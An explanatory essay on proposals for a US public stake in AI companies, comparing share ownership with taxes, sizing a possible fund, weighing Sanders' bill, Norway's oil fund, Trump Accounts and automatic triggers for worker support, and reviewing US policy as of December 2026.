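A government ownership stake is harder for companies to avoid than a tax on profits. Suppose a company earns $100 and reports $60 of it in a foreign subsidiary that pays no tax. The 21 percent US corporate tax raises $8.40 from the other $40. If the government instead owned 21 percent of the company and charged no tax, its share of the profit would be $21, wherever the company reported it. But shareholders receive cash only when a company pays dividends or buys back shares, or when they sell. The company could also issue new shares to its staff, which would reduce the government's percentage.

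Public ownership might also last longer than a tax. A president and narrow majorities in Congress can cut a tax rate, but the economists expect giving up shares to face larger political and legal obstacles. They may be too optimistic, because a government short of money could be tempted to sell its shares, and Congress could authorize the sale by the same narrow majorities.

Finally, people may see income from shares as something they own instead of something the government took from others. The economists cite the writer Noah Smith, who argues that taxes seem adversarial while public stakes suggest common interests, even though the mathematics is similar.

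Government ownership of shares is mathematically similar to a tax only if the government gets the shares for free. A tax transfers money from owners to the public. When the government pays $100 for $100 of shares, nobody is richer or poorer that day. The public gains later only if the shares earn more than the government pays to borrow the money, or more than taxpayers could have earned with it.

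Shares could still work as insurance, because their value might rise as wages and wage taxes fell. But share prices already include the profits that investors expect. According to Harvard Griffin GSAS, the US stock market was worth more than $75 trillion in 2026, about two and a half times the country's annual output and a record ratio. A fund that bought now would make unusually high returns only if AI became more profitable than investors expected. If profits fell short of their expectations, the fund would lose money while the government collected less capital gains tax.

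### How large would a fund have to be?

Proposals for a public stake in AI vary widely in size. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has floated having leading AI companies each give the government 5 percent of their shares, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Senator Bernie Sanders wants 50 percent. His bill would create a fund worth $7 trillion at current prices, according to his *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*.

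The table assumes the government spends 3 percent of a fund's value each year, the guideline Norway follows for its oil fund. It leaves out interest on any money the government borrows to buy the shares.

| Public holding | Value | Annual income | Per American |
|---|---|---|---|
| A modest purchase | $100 billion | $3 billion | $9 |
| 5% of the companies in Sanders' bill | $700 billion | $21 billion | $60 |
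| 50% of the same companies | $7 trillion | $210 billion | $620 |
| Enough to replace $330 billion a year | $11 trillion | $330 billion | $970 |

The last row matches the revenue the government could lose if labor's share of national income fell by ten points. A fund of that size would own about 15 percent of the US stock market. A modest purchase would do almost nothing for the budget, so its main value would be to establish the fund's rules and management before much money was at stake.

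Sanders promises each person more than $1,000 a year by assuming a 5 percent dividend, which would total $350 billion a year. Fast-growing companies usually reinvest most of their profits, so the fund might have to sell shares or use its votes to demand larger payouts. A 40 percent drop in share prices would take $2.8 trillion from the fund and reduce payments to the public. Sanders states that the companies would bear such losses and the government would not, but this is true only in the sense that the government would owe nothing, since it would have paid nothing for the shares.

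### Where the money comes from

A government can borrow to buy shares, as Japan's has done for decades. If the US government borrowed $1 trillion at 4 percent and bought shares that returned 7 percent, it would make $30 billion a year. If the shares instead fell by 40 percent, it would lose $400 billion and still owe the full $1 trillion.

Budget rules could hide that risk. If official projections counted the expected 7 percent return without adjustment, borrowing to buy shares would always seem to reduce the deficit, and lawmakers could appear to balance the budget by borrowing enough. Dynan and colleagues warn that Congress might then make tax and spending decisions it would later regret. It would be safer to count no more than the return on government bonds until the extra gains arrived. The usual debt figure, by contrast, would make the purchase look worse than it is, because federal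 debt held by the public would rise by about 3 percent of GDP on the day of the purchase, even though the government would own shares worth the same amount.

A tax paid in shares avoids borrowing. The economists cite Bearer-Friend and Polcz, who proposed that companies making generative AI hand over equity once. For example, a company with 100 million shares could issue another 100 million to the government. The public would then own half the company, and each existing share would represent half as much of it. A one-time tax on existing companies does little to discourage investment that has already happened, but investors might expect Congress to repeat the tax and put less money into new companies.

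Congress would also have to define an AI company. Sanders' tax would apply to those with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Any company over that threshold would owe half its stock, so some companies would try to stay just below it. Large companies would have to separate their AI business from their other businesses. That makes the tax easier to apply to a company like Google, but breaking up the company could do more harm than the problem it solves. Garman's proposal, which the economists also cite, would avoid the need for a definition by making all companies contribute.

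### What should the fund own, and who should vote?

A fund that bought only listed shares would be simple to run but could miss much of the growth. Trammell and Patel report that private companies' share of US corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent, and that AI is creating a lot of wealth in private markets. To buy in earlier, the fund would have to choose among start-ups, as venture capital investors do, and most start-ups fail. Prominent losses could turn voters against the fund. Owning foreign companies would spread the risk but weaken the idea that Americans were sharing in something they had built together.

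Sanders wants an active fund, which would vote its shares instead of leaving decisions to the companies as a passive fund would. A seven-member commission could block decisions it considered harmful and help to slow AI down. But the commission would also pay a dividend to every American, and delaying a risky product could reduce that dividend. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list and the Senate would confirm them, but they would still face pressure from politicians and shareholders.

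Even a small passive stake could affect regulation. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, raises the conflict between owning AI companies and regulating them. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want a public stake partly as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. If so, the public would take on some of the companies' risks as well as share their gains. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that critics of government stakes overlook their civic benefits. Those benefits are more plausible if the fund publishes its votes and a separate agency regulates the companies.

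### Norway's fund is a different case

Sanders cites Norway as a precedent. Common Dreams notes that Norway's fund is similar in purpose but gets its money from oil. The country saved part of its oil windfall and used it to buy shares. The US government has no comparable surplus, so it would have to borrow the money, raise taxes or take the shares from their owners.

The two funds would also invest differently. Norway's fund invests only abroad, in thousands of companies, and may hold no more than 10 percent of the voting shares in any one of them. Those rules spread the risk and limit the government's influence over Norwegian business. Sanders' fund would invest only in one domestic industry and own half of each company. Norway's 3 percent spending guideline roughly matches the return it expects after inflation, which preserves the fund for future generations. An American fund that spent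 5 percent a year would slowly shrink unless AI companies kept returning more than that.

Cameron (2026) makes a related argument in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that AI companies are too different from the industries behind Norway's and Alaska's funds. An AI company can open its next laboratory in another country, while oil stays in the ground until someone extracts it. The comparison with those funds is more useful for a broad, passive fund than for one that owns half the AI industry.

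### Shares for each person

Instead of one national fund, the government could give people their own accounts. Dynan and colleagues describe two extremes. At one extreme, each person receives a claim on a national fund at birth or on reaching adulthood, cannot sell it or borrow against it, and eventually turns it into a pension. This design is cheap to run and protects people from bad investment decisions, but they may not feel that they own anything. At the other, each young adult receives shares in a fund that tracks almost the whole US stock market and can sell them at any time, perhaps with a penalty for selling early. Some people would spend the money or invest it badly.

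A compromise would let people cash in claims after certain life events. Including job loss would make the accounts more useful during a wave of layoffs.

The United States has already started a version of this. The 2025 tax law created Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children. The government contributes $1,000 for each child born from 2025 through 2028. In remarks published on govinfo, President Trump said families, employers and others could add up to $5,000, and that with modest contributions an account should reach at least $50,000 by the child's 18th birthday.

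At a 7 percent annual return, the government's $1,000 alone would grow to about $3,400. Reaching $50,000 would take about $1,400 more every year. A family that added the full $5,000 a year would have about $175,000, still less than the $200,000 to $300,000 that Trump called most likely. The accounts could therefore widen the gap between rich and poor children. Companies have promised to match the government's $1,000, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Highlights Corporate and Philanthropic Commitments Announced Following the Trump Accounts Summit*. But this help may go mainly to children whose parents work for those companies. A child born in 2026 also can't use the money until 2044, so the accounts wouldn't help someone who lost a job to AI in 2030.

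### Automatic triggers

Congress could pass a law now that takes effect only if conditions get worse. Dynan and colleagues suggest starting a form of Trade Adjustment Assistance if unemployment stays above a set level, or having the government buy stock if capital's share of income rises above a set threshold. Opponents would then have to pass a new law to stop the program, while today they only have to block a bill.

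A bill Senator Ron Wyden introduced on October 23, 2026, has such a trigger. Unemployment benefits could last 52 weeks, instead of up to 26, when the unemployment rate reaches 8.5 percent, according to Blake's *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (2026). If the trigger used the national rate, about 7.7 million more people than in November would have to be unemployed to reach it.

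AI could easily do damage without setting off that trigger. In the economists' most drastic scenario, unemployment rises by only two percentage points over thirty years. If it started at 4 percent, it would reach 6 percent, and the extension to 52 weeks would never begin, even though AI had displaced 10 million people. Most of them would have left the labor force, so they would not be counted as unemployed. Even a 5 percent trigger would take about fifteen years to reach if the rate rose steadily.

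The trigger would also come late in an ordinary recession. The recession linked to the financial crisis began in December 2007, but unemployment did not pass 8.5 percent until March 2009. Someone who lost a job in early 2008 would have used up 26 weeks of benefits long before then. Congress had to pass a separate extension in the meantime.

Triggers can also fire for the wrong reason. Unemployment jumped above 14 percent in April 2020, but most of the people laid off expected to return to their old jobs. Longer benefits made sense for them, but a program that retrained waiters for new careers would have wasted money because many restaurants reopened within months. Requiring high unemployment to last half a year would prevent some of these mistakes, but would add half a year to the delay when the job losses were permanent.

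The share of people aged 25 to 54 who have jobs might be a better trigger for worker support. It falls when people lose their jobs, whether they look for new ones or give up, and retirement affects it much less than it affects the overall participation rate. Price and Suresh also recommend monitoring economic indicators while preparing for a loss of revenue, although officials would have to decide which indicators matter.

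Capital's share of income would be a poor trigger for buying company shares. Suppose Congress had decided to start when labor's share of business output fell below 53 percent. The figure was 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, so the government would have begun buying, although AI can't explain all of the decline. Statisticians could later revise the figure to 53.1 percent, after the government had bought the shares.

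A trigger could also fire too late. If investors come to expect that AI will double a company's profits, its share price might jump from $100 to $200 immediately, years before those profits appear in national statistics. A government that waited for the statistics would pay $200 and miss the gain it wanted to share. Small, regular purchases that start early make more sense for a fund, while triggers are better suited to helping workers.

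### Critics of planning for extremes

Muresianu, writing for the Tax Foundation before the study came out, argues that lawmakers should not design tax policy around the most extreme forecasts. Countries that adopted new technology slowly have often fallen behind. Muresianu cites Japan's slow adoption of software and research linking Europe's slower growth since 2000 to weaker investment in technology. A tax meant to guard against mass unemployment could therefore make a country poorer even if mass unemployment never came.

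This objection applies more to special taxes on AI than to the economists' small programs, which would do little to slow the technology. Muresianu also favors some early action. He would raise the limit on tax deductions for worker training and change how employers pay for unemployment insurance. Under the current system, companies that lay off more people pay a higher tax rate, which can make them reluctant to hire someone who is changing careers. Charging every company the same rate would make hiring less risky, but it would also remove a small penalty on companies that replace their staff with AI.

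Dynan and colleagues did not estimate what early action would cost if the worst scenarios never happened. They think the costs might not be large, because trade and other technologies will keep eliminating jobs, so better support for laid-off workers would be useful even without AI.

A rough calculation supports the economists' case for worker assistance. If a new TAA gave 300,000 people a year $15,000 of wage insurance and $10,000 of training each, it would cost $7.5 billion a year. Over thirty years, that would add less than 1 percent of GDP to federal debt. A fund that bought $100 billion of shares could lose $40 billion in a crash, or about 0.1 percent of GDP. The bigger risk is that Congress would not keep the fund small or passive. The economists acknowledge that rules against political interference might erode over time.

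### What the US government had done by December 2026

In early December, the main proposals to help workers displaced by AI were still bills. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* describes several, many of which would create training programs. Wyden's bill would also set national minimum standards for unemployment benefits and cover more kinds of workers. Its cosponsors include Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, but Republicans control the Senate.

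A bill Senator Mark Kelly introduced in September would create a federal trust fund for workers, job seekers and communities, according to his *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026). One endorser praises the bill's detailed revenue proposals, so the bill goes further than Kelly's earlier plan, which left the choice of tax open.

The White House had been more active on safety than on jobs. On September 29, AI executives signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on the safety of the most advanced models, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That same month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two binding AI safety bills.

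Public ownership has some support in both parties. The Trump administration took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, though its aim was to strengthen American chip production, not to share the gains from AI. In June 2026 Trump told reporters that making the public partners in AI companies "would be a beautiful thing", Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*. He and Sanders would still have to agree on how much the public should own, how the government would get the shares, and whether it should use its shareholder votes to slow AI down.
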